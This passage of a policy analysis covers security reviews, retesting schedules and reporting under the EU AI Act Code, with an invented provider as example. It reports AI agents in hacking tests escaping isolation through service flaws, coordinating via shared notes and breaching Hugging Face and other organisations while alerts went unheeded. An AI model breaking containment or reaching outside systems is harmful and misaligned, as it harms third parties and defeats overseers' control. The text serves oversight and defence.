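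The AI Office has begun to work out what independence and competence mean for model evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited organisations to a workshop on requirements for outsiders who evaluate models and assess systemic risk. Experts from 19 organisations attended online on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office showed them a proposed system for scoring evaluators on independence and competence. Their feedback was mostly positive, but they raised some concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and its criteria for financial and management independence. In October the office published its replies, which it describes as its current views and may revise.

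The published summary doesn't mention security reviewers. The European Commission links the workshop to Article 55(1)(b), on assessing and mitigating systemic risk, whereas cybersecurity is in point (d). It chose the participants for their record in evaluating models and their thinking on AI governance, so an organisation could score very well without being able to tell whether a network is secure.

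The work on independence should still be useful to security reviewers, because the Code's definition of "independent external" also applies to them. If the AI Office decides what share of income from one provider makes an evaluator dependent, a security reviewer above that share will struggle to call itself independent.

### Scope, access and time

Corvane's reviewers should start from its assurance case. They should be free to choose which records to examine and which people to question, because a company that picks the sample can steer them away from problems. The report should name any system that Corvane excludes from the scope.

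The scope should also include the Security Goal itself. Objective (1) is about whether security measures are effective, but Corvane's measures might fully meet a goal that is too low. A reviewer asked only whether Corvane meets its goal could approve its protection against criminals without mentioning that foreign intelligence services are an obvious threat. The reviewer should therefore give an opinion on which attackers Corvane left out and why.

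The conclusions a reviewer can reach depend on their access. Gomez and colleagues divide the information auditors might see into four types. The examples from Corvane show how each is used.

| Type of information | Example at Corvane | What the reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Security policies, organisation chart | Who is supposed to do what |
| Procedural | The assurance case, the design of the export controls | Whether the controls would work if everyone followed them |
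| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, red-team reports | Whether people follow them |
| Technical | Logs, live settings, code | Whether the systems behave as the staff believe |

A review that stops at the second row can be cheap and quick, but it examines only a description of Corvane's security. To check the claim about C3, the reviewers need to reach the fourth row, at least for the servers that hold the weights. They almost never need the weights, because they can use Corvane's decoy file to see how an export works and the logs to see who has moved the real file.

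Gomez and colleagues list tiers of access, clean rooms, and limits on time and volume as ways to reduce the danger from technical access. In a clean room, the reviewer can inspect sensitive material but take nothing away. Under Appendix 4.4 of the Code, a provider must also run background checks on contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. This will include some reviewers.

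If the provider still considers some evidence too sensitive to share with the external reviewer, its internal auditors can inspect it and answer the reviewer's written questions. The reviewer's report should state which conclusions depend on those answers.

The Code does not specify how long a security review should take, so Corvane could base the length on the claim it wants the review to support. Checking the design of six groups of controls might take a few weeks, but checking that they worked for six months cannot finish until those six months are over.

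### Who receives the findings

The reviewers should report to the person responsible for assurance under Measure 8.1 and to the board committee that oversees risk. If they report to the head of security, that person can soften the findings or delay them until after a release. The committee should also approve the contract and the fee, so that an executive who dislikes a report can't replace the firm.

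Corvane needs to see a draft of the review, because reviewers make mistakes about unfamiliar systems. It should be able to correct facts and add its own reply, but the reviewers should decide the conclusions. If they disagree about how serious a weakness is, the board should see both opinions. It also helps to keep the draft so that the committee can see what changed.

Publishing the findings of a security review needs a separate agreement. Measure 3.5 gives some protection to outside evaluators who study released models, since the provider promises not to retaliate against those who follow the rules and normally can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days. Samwald and colleagues offer security reviewers less protection. When available review reports go to the AI Office with the Model Report, the reviewers keep control over publishing their findings, subject to existing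 confidentiality duties. Almost any security contract will include such duties, so in practice the provider will usually decide whether the findings are published. Corvane's contract could at least let the firm correct a public statement that misrepresents its conclusions.

Review findings need the same follow-up as red-team findings, and the reviewers should inspect each repair before anyone closes the finding. If Corvane decides to accept a weakness, the assurance case should list it as a known gap.

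### How strong the conclusion is

Auditors offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the reviewer gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that Corvane's export controls were effective. For limited assurance, the reviewer does less work and states only that nothing came to light to suggest that the controls were ineffective. Neither is a guarantee, and a press release can easily leave unclear which one the reviewer gave. Signatories promise to obtain "assurance", but the Code doesn't specify a level.

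Reviewers can also check a control's design or its operation. A design check establishes whether the control, as it stands on a given date, would work if people used it as intended, while an operation check establishes whether it did work over a period. For example, Corvane requires two people to approve every export of C3. A reviewer can check the design of this rule in a day by reading it, inspecting the settings and trying an export with one approval. To check its operation, the reviewer has to look at the exports people actually made.

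The US credit bureau Equifax, which was breached in 2017, might have passed a security review that checked only its documents. Gomez and colleagues recount that the company had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

Combining these choices gives four possible conclusions about Corvane's approval rule.

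| | Design, on 15 December 2026 | Operation, from 1 November 2026 to 30 April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited assurance | Nothing suggested that the rule was unsuitable | Nothing suggested that the rule had failed |
| Reasonable assurance | The rule was suitable | The rule worked throughout |

Even the strongest of these usually depends on samples. Suppose Corvane's staff exported C3 between approved systems 400 times in the six months, and 20 of those exports lacked a second approval. A reviewer who checks 25 exports at random has a 27 per cent chance of missing all 20. If the reviewer checks 60, the chance falls to about 4 per cent, which many auditors would accept.

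A thief needs only one export to steal a model's weights. If one of 400 exports lacked a second approval, a reviewer who checked 60 at random would miss it 85 per cent of the time. For controls that protect the weights, the reviewer should therefore compare the whole export log with the list of approvals, which software can do in minutes. This comparison covers only logged exports, so the reviewer also has to look for ways to copy the weights out without being logged.

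A reviewer also can't give reasonable assurance on Corvane's claim about C3 for the whole period until May 2027 at the earliest, because the claim runs to 30 April. For most of the winter, the board has to rely on the December check of design and on its own tests. If something changes, such as a move to a new data centre, a short extra review can help. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks.

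An opinion on controls is also narrower than the claim Corvane wants to support. The approval rule may have worked throughout while criminals found a way around it. To assess that risk, the reviewers have to judge the argument that the controls would stop attackers, using the red team's results as evidence. Corvane should ask for this explicitly, since a firm used to checking controls one by one may not offer it.

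### What providers have disclosed

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance at leading AI developers was still largely confined to narrow technical questions. They saw little evidence that it covered company-wide controls or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. The outside checks that developers have published vary considerably in how much they reveal about security.

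| Outside party | What it examined | Value as evidence that the weights are safe |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, which evaluate AI models | What models can or tend to do, including deception and hacking | None directly, because they tested models |
| METR | Anthropic's own analysis of the risk that its models carry out sabotage | Slight, as one part of the insider threat |
| Auditors for ISO and SOC 2, two common kinds of security attestation | Controls that OpenAI and Anthropic declared | Some, within the declared scope |
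| SpecterOps, a security firm | OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems, through simulated attacks | Possibly high, but OpenAI's announcement gave no detection rates |

METR's work on sabotage is the closest of these to a review of a provider's own case, because METR assessed, as an outsider, an argument that Anthropic had written. The work overlaps with security because the Code includes sabotage by models among insider threats. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and didn't directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. This protects secrets well, but it means the conclusion depends on Anthropic's answers.

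Companies also describe their own compliance. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Readers can learn from such statements which measures a company believes it has in place, but the statements can't replace external validation.

A provider could publish more about an external security review without helping attackers. It could give the reviewer's name, the dates, the systems in and out of scope, the level of assurance, and the number of serious findings still open when the review ended. Naming the reviewer carries some risk, because attackers might target its files. Corvane could wait to name its reviewers until the work is over and they have deleted any material they were allowed to keep.

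## When to test again

A security test shows how well a provider was protected on the days the testers worked. Afterwards the provider hires people, moves servers and trains new models, and attackers get better tools. Corvane, the invented provider, will get the last results of its winter tests of C3 on 26 February 2027. It then has to decide how long it can rely on them and which events should prompt an earlier test.

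The Code sets several deadlines for reassessing risk but none for the next red-team exercise, external review or staff test. Appendix 4.5 describes their timing only as "frequent", "regular" or "periodic". A provider has to work out its test dates from duties that Samwald and colleagues wrote for other purposes.

### The Code's deadlines and triggers

| Duty | Interval or deadline | What triggers it earlier |
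|---|---|---|
| Assess the Framework (Measure 1.3) | Every 12 months, starting when the model goes on the market | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework, or the provider's adherence to it, or will do so |
| Assess all systemic risks in full (Measure 1.2) | Before each model goes on the market | The same conditions as for a Model Report update |
| Update the Model Report (Measure 7.6) | At least every six months for the provider's most capable models | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds |
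| Check who may access interfaces to unreleased weights (Appendix 4.3) | At least every six months | None stated |
| Report a serious incident (Measure 9.3) | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | Not applicable |
| Red-team exercises, external reviews, staff tests (Appendix 4.5) | None | None stated |

In the Framework assessment, the provider judges whether its processes suit its models now and over the next 12 months. It also lists every time it failed to follow the Framework, explains why, and plans how to avoid a repeat. A provider can use this list of failures to give "frequent" a definite meaning. If Corvane's Framework promises a red-team exercise every year, Corvane has to record a missed exercise as a failure. METR's (2025) sample framework, which is built on the Code, has a separate heading for assessment triggers, and security triggers could go there too.

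A signatory can skip the six-monthly Model Report update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and ways of being used haven't changed, if a more capable model will be on the market in less than a month, or if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. All three exceptions concern the model itself, so Corvane could move C3 to a badly guarded building and still qualify for the first.

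The duty to update when the case for accepting the risk fails should cover that move, but it depends on Corvane noticing. The examples in Measure 7.6 don't include a security measure that has stopped working, although Measure 1.3 gives that example for the Framework. Corvane can fill this gap through Measure 7.2, which requires it to list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification. If one of them occurs, Corvane must update. The list could include a new storage site, an unexplained copy of the weights, or a red-team finding still open after 30 days.

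The incident deadlines are the strictest in the chapter. A provider has two days to report that its model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights and cyberattacks. It has ten days to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

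### Reusing old evidence

Under recital (c) of the Code, signatories "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate" to the model's risks. Without this rule, a company that releases a model every two months would need six full rounds of security testing a year, even though a single red-team exercise on the EU financial sector's timetable can take 15 months. But in recital (a), signatories also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their protections work, so a provider has to be able to explain why an old result still applies.

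A rough calculation shows how quickly a clean test result can lose its value. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each week that a change at Corvane opens a new route to the weights, and that only a test would find it. The chance that no route has opened after n weeks is then 0.98^n.

| Time since the test | Chance that no new route has opened |
|---|---|
| 9 weeks (about one release cycle) | 83% |
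| 26 weeks | 59% |
| 52 weeks | 35% |

With these numbers, the result is more likely wrong than right from the 35th week. Corvane can estimate its own rate from simple, frequent checks. If a monthly automated scan finds about one new gap a year, 2 per cent a week is about right, though the scan will miss some gaps. The rate also varies, because a move to a new building opens more gaps than a quiet month does. A provider therefore needs to retest after such events as well as at set intervals.

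### One year with six releases

Suppose C3 is Corvane's first model with systemic risk and goes on the EU market on 1 April 2027. Five more models follow at two-month intervals. Most are in the same capability tier as C3, but C6 is in a higher one.

| Release | What has changed | New security evidence | Evidence Corvane can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: C3 | Everything is new | All six winter tests, with repairs and retests; access check | None |
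| June: C4 | Smaller model, same systems | Search for copies of C4; decoy transfers; external reviewers' opinion on the controls from November to April | Winter tests of the network, stolen accounts, insiders and buildings |
| August: C5 | C5 can use Corvane's internal tools; a new data centre opens | Tests of the isolation around C5; attempts to enter the new site | Winter tests of the old sites and of the approval rule |
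| October: C6 | Higher capability tier | Full red-team exercise against a stronger attacker; access check | August tests of the new site, if the stronger attacker wouldn't change the result |
| December: C7 | Four of the ten monitoring analysts have left | Decoy transfers; a drill at night | The red-team exercise, except for its detection times |
| February 2028: C8 | No large change | Search for copies; decoy transfers | Most of the autumn's evidence, with its original dates |

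Corvane must also give the AI Office a full risk assessment and a Model Report for each release, though one report may cover several models that can't be understood separately. C3's six-month update is due around 1 October. Corvane can skip it because C6 is about to be released, but if C6 slips to December, that reason no longer applies. A company whose every release beat the last could go years without a six-month update. The AI Office would still receive six reports a year, but all six could rely on the same red-team exercise.

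The Framework assessment is due by 1 April 2028. The measure doesn't specify what happens to the 12-month interval when another model goes on the market, but the interval can't sensibly restart with each release, because Corvane would then never reach the end of it.

C6 takes the most planning. Corvane expects it to reach the higher tier during training, around 1 September, so the stronger defences have to be ready by then. If Corvane follows the financial sector's timings, it needs nine weeks for threat intelligence and the attack plan, 12 for the attack and four for the testers' report. Another four for repairs and retests brings the total to 29 weeks, not counting the time to hire the testers. The work therefore has to begin on 10 February, 12 days after the result of the previous network test. The attack would begin in mid-April, so the stronger defences must be running four and a half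 months before C6 is expected to reach the higher tier.

### Changes that end a result's validity

When Corvane opens a new data centre, the entry tests at its old sites remain valid, but the new site has not been tested. Moving a model there also casts doubt on earlier evidence about copies and access, because the move creates temporary copies and engineers often grant each other extra access during it. After the move, Corvane should search for copies again and check that the extra access has been withdrawn.

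When a model reaches a higher tier, the old test results remain true but no longer show whether its security is adequate. Corvane showed that a particular team with a particular budget failed to reach the weights. If C6 would attract a foreign intelligence service, Corvane needs a stronger test team. Old findings of weakness remain more useful than old clean results, because a route that was open to criminals is also open to spies unless someone has closed it.

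Tool access is easy to overlook as a reason to test again because it doesn't change the building, the staff or the network. But C5 can run commands on machines, which C4 could not do. Any test that treated the model as a file outsiders might steal must now also treat it as a possible intruder. Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, signatories define trigger points for lighter evaluations of the model, and Samwald and colleagues mention new affordances, meaning new things a model can do or reach, as one possible trigger. Corvane could also test the isolation at that trigger.

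Staff changes affect the access list first. If Corvane removes old access only at its six-monthly checks, someone who changes jobs at a random time keeps that access for three months on average. Corvane should therefore remove access on the day of the change and use the six-monthly check to catch any cases it missed. When people leave the monitoring team, its response times also go out of date, as happened in December, even though every tool still works.

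For each result it reuses, Corvane can record the original test date, what has changed since, and who decided that the result still applies. A reader of C8's Model Report should be able to see that an attack dated July 2027 supports a claim made in February 2028.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how such triggers work in practice. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most of these dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

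| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents used an internal software service to reach the internet | An internal team noticed forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity inside the research network | Staff traced it to a hacking test; on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop |
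| 5 July | After the service had failed, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it | Took it offline, then repaired and rebuilt it by 6 July |
| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, through a different flaw that nobody had known about | Nothing until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Nothing; Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July |
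| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence that linked the agents to the breach | Stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and went public on 21 July |

Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. This was 52 days after the agents first got out in May.

On 27 June, the monitoring tool raised an alert and people correctly traced the cause, but they let the run continue. A test that counted alerts would have scored this as a success. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) similarly found large gaps in monitoring and governance.

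The repair of 5 and 6 July closed the known routes out of the environment, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, another attempt succeeded. The three failures were weak evidence that the repair had worked, and they revealed little about flaws that nobody had looked for. Before restarting, OpenAI could have given a separate team, with its own AI agents, several days to try to get out by any route. That team might not have found the new flaw, but the agents under test found one within about a day.

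Another cause was that agents had for weeks been leaving each other notes on the shared service about what they had learned. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't appreciate the significance of these notes. The responders were therefore repairing a software flaw while the agents that had found it went on to the next test. Some of those agents had been trained while the notes were available.

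### What the outside reviewers could examine

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page independent analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period suits the analysis's focus on how the agents cooperated. But it begins on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the decision of 27 June and the repair, and it ends before OpenAI noticed anything.

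For those decisions, readers depend mainly on OpenAI's own report. It is unusually frank, and OpenAI also engaged CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings. But OpenAI writes that it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. An external reviewer assessing whether OpenAI's response procedures work would most need the records from May and June.

OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it has since installed, which checks the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert is also not enough, since staff received one two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. A new rule for staff may be the more important change. OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within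 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Corvane can test a similar rule in an afternoon by sending staff an ambiguous alert and timing their response.

### Which duties the intrusion engaged

The clearest is incident reporting. If OpenAI first had good reason to suspect its agents on 20 July, it had until 25 July to send the AI Office an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. A Commission official told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If so, OpenAI informed the Commission by 21 July, at least four days before that deadline, although a briefing isn't necessarily the full initial report.

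It is open to argument when the reporting period began. On 5 July responders had evidence that someone controlled an internal service, and they revoked the agents' credentials. If that was a serious breach in which a model took part, the report was due on 10 July, the day before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. OpenAI could argue that nobody outside the company had suffered harm by then, which would make the event a "near miss", the Code's term for a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. A provider doesn't have to report a near miss on its own.

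A near miss that suggests the risk is no longer acceptable can still oblige a signatory to reassess its Framework and update its Model Report. The events of May and June seem to qualify. But the Code requires the update only "within a reasonable amount of time" and sets no deadline for starting the early Framework assessment, so neither duty clearly prevented OpenAI from resuming its tests on 7 July. Under the stricter Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop or use a model only if it has found the risk acceptable. The Code doesn't specify whether a near miss suspends an earlier finding that the risk was acceptable, but a provider can specify in its Framework that it does.

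The triggers also apply to other companies, because Measures 1.3 and 7.6 both cover incidents involving a "similar model", meaning one that the signatory assumes has materially similar abilities. From 21 July, any signatory running hacking tests on a comparable model had reason to ask whether its own isolation would hold.

Corvane has never checked whether a model under test could break out of its test environment. Its claim about C3 concerns criminals who start outside the company, and none of its six winter tests would show whether a model could break out. Corvane's Security Goal does cover this risk, because the Code counts models among insider threats. Before C5 gets access to internal tools, Corvane needs a seventh sub-claim, that no model under test can reach any system outside its test environment, and a test result for it.

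### Anthropic's disclosure

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", reported that Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly and that the cases dated back to April. The earliest had gone undisclosed for at least three months.

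At Anthropic, the reported cause was a mistake in the setup, which a simple check before each run might catch. For example, a harmless program could try to contact an outside address from inside the test environment, and the test would start only if the attempt failed. This check takes almost no effort, so a provider can repeat it for every run instead of once a year. It wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where agents had to find a hidden flaw before they could defeat the controls in place.

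The five-day deadline runs from the day a signatory learns of its model's involvement. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report, and the deadline never starts for a company that never notices. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). By then the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic detailed questions.

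### What OpenAI tested afterwards

After 20 July OpenAI shut down the hacking test, rebuilt the affected systems and cut most of the research environment's connections to the internet. By 23 July it reported that it had stopped all work with the family of internal models involved, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version still running. Corvane's search for copies is meant to catch that kind of omission.

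OpenAI then assessed the security of the whole research environment, partly by having its own models look for flaws. It also replayed some records of the incident through the automated review system from its products and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In another new evaluation, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Both results are encouraging for the products, but the incident happened in a research environment that used neither protection.

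The work was still in progress in August. OpenAI planned regular automated tests of its research environments, with AI agents acting as a permanent red team, and was allowing work to resume one type of task at a time. It argued that a provider can't test security once and then rely on it, because several small, unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. The calculation with Corvane's 2 per cent a week is based on the same idea. If OpenAI is right, "frequent" should mean nearly continuous for the controls that software can test, and the yearly exercise should concentrate on what software can't judge, such as whether a tired responder will stop a run.

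### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The July intrusion also revived the disagreement over whether the Act applies to a model that its provider is still testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contest the Act's reach, and Punto Informatico wrote that the Commission's broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes with the companies. The Commission official who answered the lawyers would apply the rules only once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Virkkunen said more broadly that the rules cover the models' life cycle (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

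If the duties cover the whole life cycle, the AI Office could fault a provider for weak isolation before anything escaped, but on the official's narrower account it would have to wait for an escape with effects in the EU. The lawyers' best argument is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out research models not yet on the market.

That argument fits some models in the July intrusion better than others. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI was testing a variant of a product. In the Code's glossary, a "model" generally includes its versions with few or no safeguards. The glossary doesn't bind a court interpreting the Act, but a signatory would find it awkward to argue against that definition.

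The fixed intervals are little help with a model that is never released. No Model Report falls due for it, and it doesn't start the 12-month period for the Framework assessment. Of the intervals in the Code, only the six-monthly access check clearly applies. Everything else depends on the provider noticing a trigger.

A provider shouldn't wait for a court to settle the question before it tests its isolation. Even if the rules don't apply until an agent has escaped, as the official reads them, the AI Office can then ask why the provider thought its environment was secure. The only useful answer is a test done before the escape.

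## What the AI Office receives and how it can check it

The AI Office gets most of its information about a provider's security from the provider itself. Providers that have signed the Code describe their security measures in the Model Report. Since August 2026 the office has also been able to demand further evidence from any provider, whether or not it signed the Code, but it has little power to inspect a provider's security directly.

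### What a signatory has to send

Measure 7.3(3) of the Code asks for five things about security in each Model Report:

1. the Security Goal
2. all the security measures that the signatory has put in place
3. how those measures meet the goal
4. how far they align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on weights
5. if the signatory has departed from a default in Appendix 4, why its alternative achieves the same objective

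Red-teaming and staff tests count as measures under Appendix 4.5, so Corvane, the invented provider, has to mention that it runs them, but none of the five items requires it to report the results. The third item comes closest, because Corvane would find it hard to explain how its measures stop ten professional criminals without describing what happened when it hired professionals to try. But a signatory could still cover all five items by writing its explanation from design documents alone.

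Under Measure 7.4, a signatory provides any available reports from independent evaluators of its model and, under point (1)(b), from independent external security reviews, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow.

The signatory has to justify the absence of a model evaluator, but not the absence of a security review. If C3's report contains no security review, the AI Office can't tell without asking whether Corvane judged its own staff good enough, had a review that its contract keeps secret, or never considered one. A careful provider will explain the absence in advance, in two or three sentences.

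Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office gets access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, and to any update within five business days. The signatory may redact only what applicable national security law requires, so it cannot redact information to protect trade secrets or avoid embarrassment.

The exception could still remove the most important information. If a government agency helps a developer defend itself against foreign spies, secrecy law is most likely to cover that work. The defences against states would then be redacted from what the AI Office reads, though it would see the defences against criminals in full. Providers can reduce this problem by marking each redaction and naming the law that requires it.

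A signatory acting in good faith may also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version immediately. The interim version must explain why the model's risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to describe the security measures. A model can therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office receives a description of how its provider protects the weights.

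Reports like these would be valuable to a thief, and the AI Office will hold one from almost every leading developer. The Code lets the office specify secure channels for sending them. The Code also requires only a "description" of the measures, so Corvane can explain which kind of weakness its testers used without naming the server.

### What the public sees

Signatories publish much less than they give the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2 they publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safety or security measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the measures in place. If a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, its provider doesn't have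 to publish a summary.

On security, a public summary would probably need to say only "We protect our weights with encryption, strict access controls and regular external testing." Providers are clearly right to remove some details, such as an open route to the weights. But the provider chooses what to remove, and only the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report. Measure 10.2 doesn't call for this comparison, so a misleading summary could stay online until an official happens to notice.

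### How to read a Model Report's security section

Officials, board members and auditors who have the full text can start with eight questions.

| Question | Bad sign |
|---|---|
| Which attackers does the Security Goal name? | It leaves out foreign intelligence services without giving a reason |
| Which model, versions and dates does each claim cover? | "Our models", with no date |
| What result would have refuted the claim? | No result could have |
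| Who tested it, for how long and with what help? | "Leading experts" |
| What did they find, and who retested the repairs? | Only successes |
| What did nobody test? | No known gaps |
| Did the provider skip or replace any default measure? | "Not appropriate", with no explanation |
| Did an outsider review the security as a whole? | No mention either way |

The two sample entries below describe Corvane's protection of C3 in the Model Report due on 1 April 2027. The first is weak:

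> Corvane protects C3 with multiple layers of security aligned with RAND SL3. We regularly run red-team exercises with leading external experts and monitor 95 per cent of our devices 24 hours a day. Our measures meet the Security Goal.

The second is strong:

> We claimed that a group of ten professionals with EUR 1 million and no access at the start could not reach any system that holds C3. An outside team of five tested this by attacking over the internet and the office network from 2 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. For six weeks they failed to get in. On 14 December we gave them a researcher's laptop, and on 16 December they opened a session on a server that holds C3. They could not export our decoy file, because exports need a second person's approval. Our security team did not notice the session. We treat the claim as refuted for attackers who obtain a staff laptop. On 1 February we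 blocked logins from staff laptops to these servers, and on 19 February the same team failed to repeat the attack. We installed detection software on the servers on 5 March and have not yet tested it. We did not test suppliers. The testers spent 60 person-weeks, compared with about 170 for the group in the claim. The head of network security owns this claim.

Every sentence of the weak entry could be true even if nobody monitors the servers that hold the weights or has checked whether ten professionals could break into them.

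The strong entry contains worse news, but it is more useful to an official, who can ask why Corvane hasn't tested the detection software or why it used the same team for the retest. The official can also judge how much it matters that the testers had about a third as much working time as the criminals.

Corvane's public summary could also give the team's size, the length of the attack and the result of the retest without helping a thief.

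A company may fear that a frank entry in its Model Report will lead to an investigation. EU financial authorities can ease this fear among banks by keeping the person who manages a bank's security test separate from the bank's supervisors. The AI Office both reads the Model Reports and prepares enforcement. If it treats every admitted weakness as an infringement, it will get fewer frank entries.

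### The powers in force since 2 August 2026

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may turn to formal powers if they don't settle its concerns. Those powers belong to the Commission, which acts through the office.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Use for security |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information from a provider | Obtain test reports, reviews and logs that the Model Report left out |
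| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do it, and require access | Examine the model and possibly the machines that run it |
| 93 | Request corrective measures, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Act on a serious risk |
| 101 | Impose fines | Penalise poor protection, false answers or refused access |

Article 91 is the most useful for checking security. A request under it can cover the documents that providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55 and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). That could include the testers' full report, the reviewers' findings or a list of overdue fixes. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong answers. A company can let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for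 what they send.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*. A company with EUR 20 billion in turnover could be fined up to EUR 600 million, while the ceiling for any company with turnover below EUR 500 million is EUR 15 million. A provider can be fined if it intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, ignores a request, refuses access to a model, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

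The AI Office has a reason to ask formally for information it already has, because the fine for misleading information applies to replies under Article 91, and it isn't clear that a voluntary report under the Code counts as one. If an official asks Corvane under Article 91 to confirm a sentence from its Model Report, Corvane risks a fine for confirming it falsely.

Article 93, as adopted in 2024, has a gap on security. It lets the Commission ask providers to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but the security duty is in Article 55. The Commission can also ask for mitigation measures after a model evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. A security failure such as an unlocked server room may not meet that condition, because the model itself may do nothing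 alarming in an evaluation. The Commission could still ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, fine it for breaching Article 55, or, if the provider offers to fix the problem, make that commitment legally binding.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for fines. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. After the European Commission sends its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, plus annexes. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

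The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. If Corvane left the servers holding its model weights badly protected until a repair in 2029, it could face a fine until 2034, or as late as 2039 if the Commission kept investigating. The long period is useful because thefts can take years to discover.

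### Whether officials can test or visit the company

Evaluations under Article 92 may extend to a provider's networks and buildings, although the article describes them as evaluations "of the general-purpose AI model". One of their two purposes, in the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is to assess a provider's compliance with the Act where its answers under Article 91 are insufficient, and compliance includes adequate protection of the model's physical infrastructure. The other purpose is to investigate systemic risks.

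The implementing regulation lets the Commission demand several kinds of access for an evaluation, including access to source code, model weights and "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model, and any level of access that the provider's employees have. The access must suit the evaluation's objectives. An official could therefore probably log in to the machines that run C3 and check whether an administrator can read its weights from memory.

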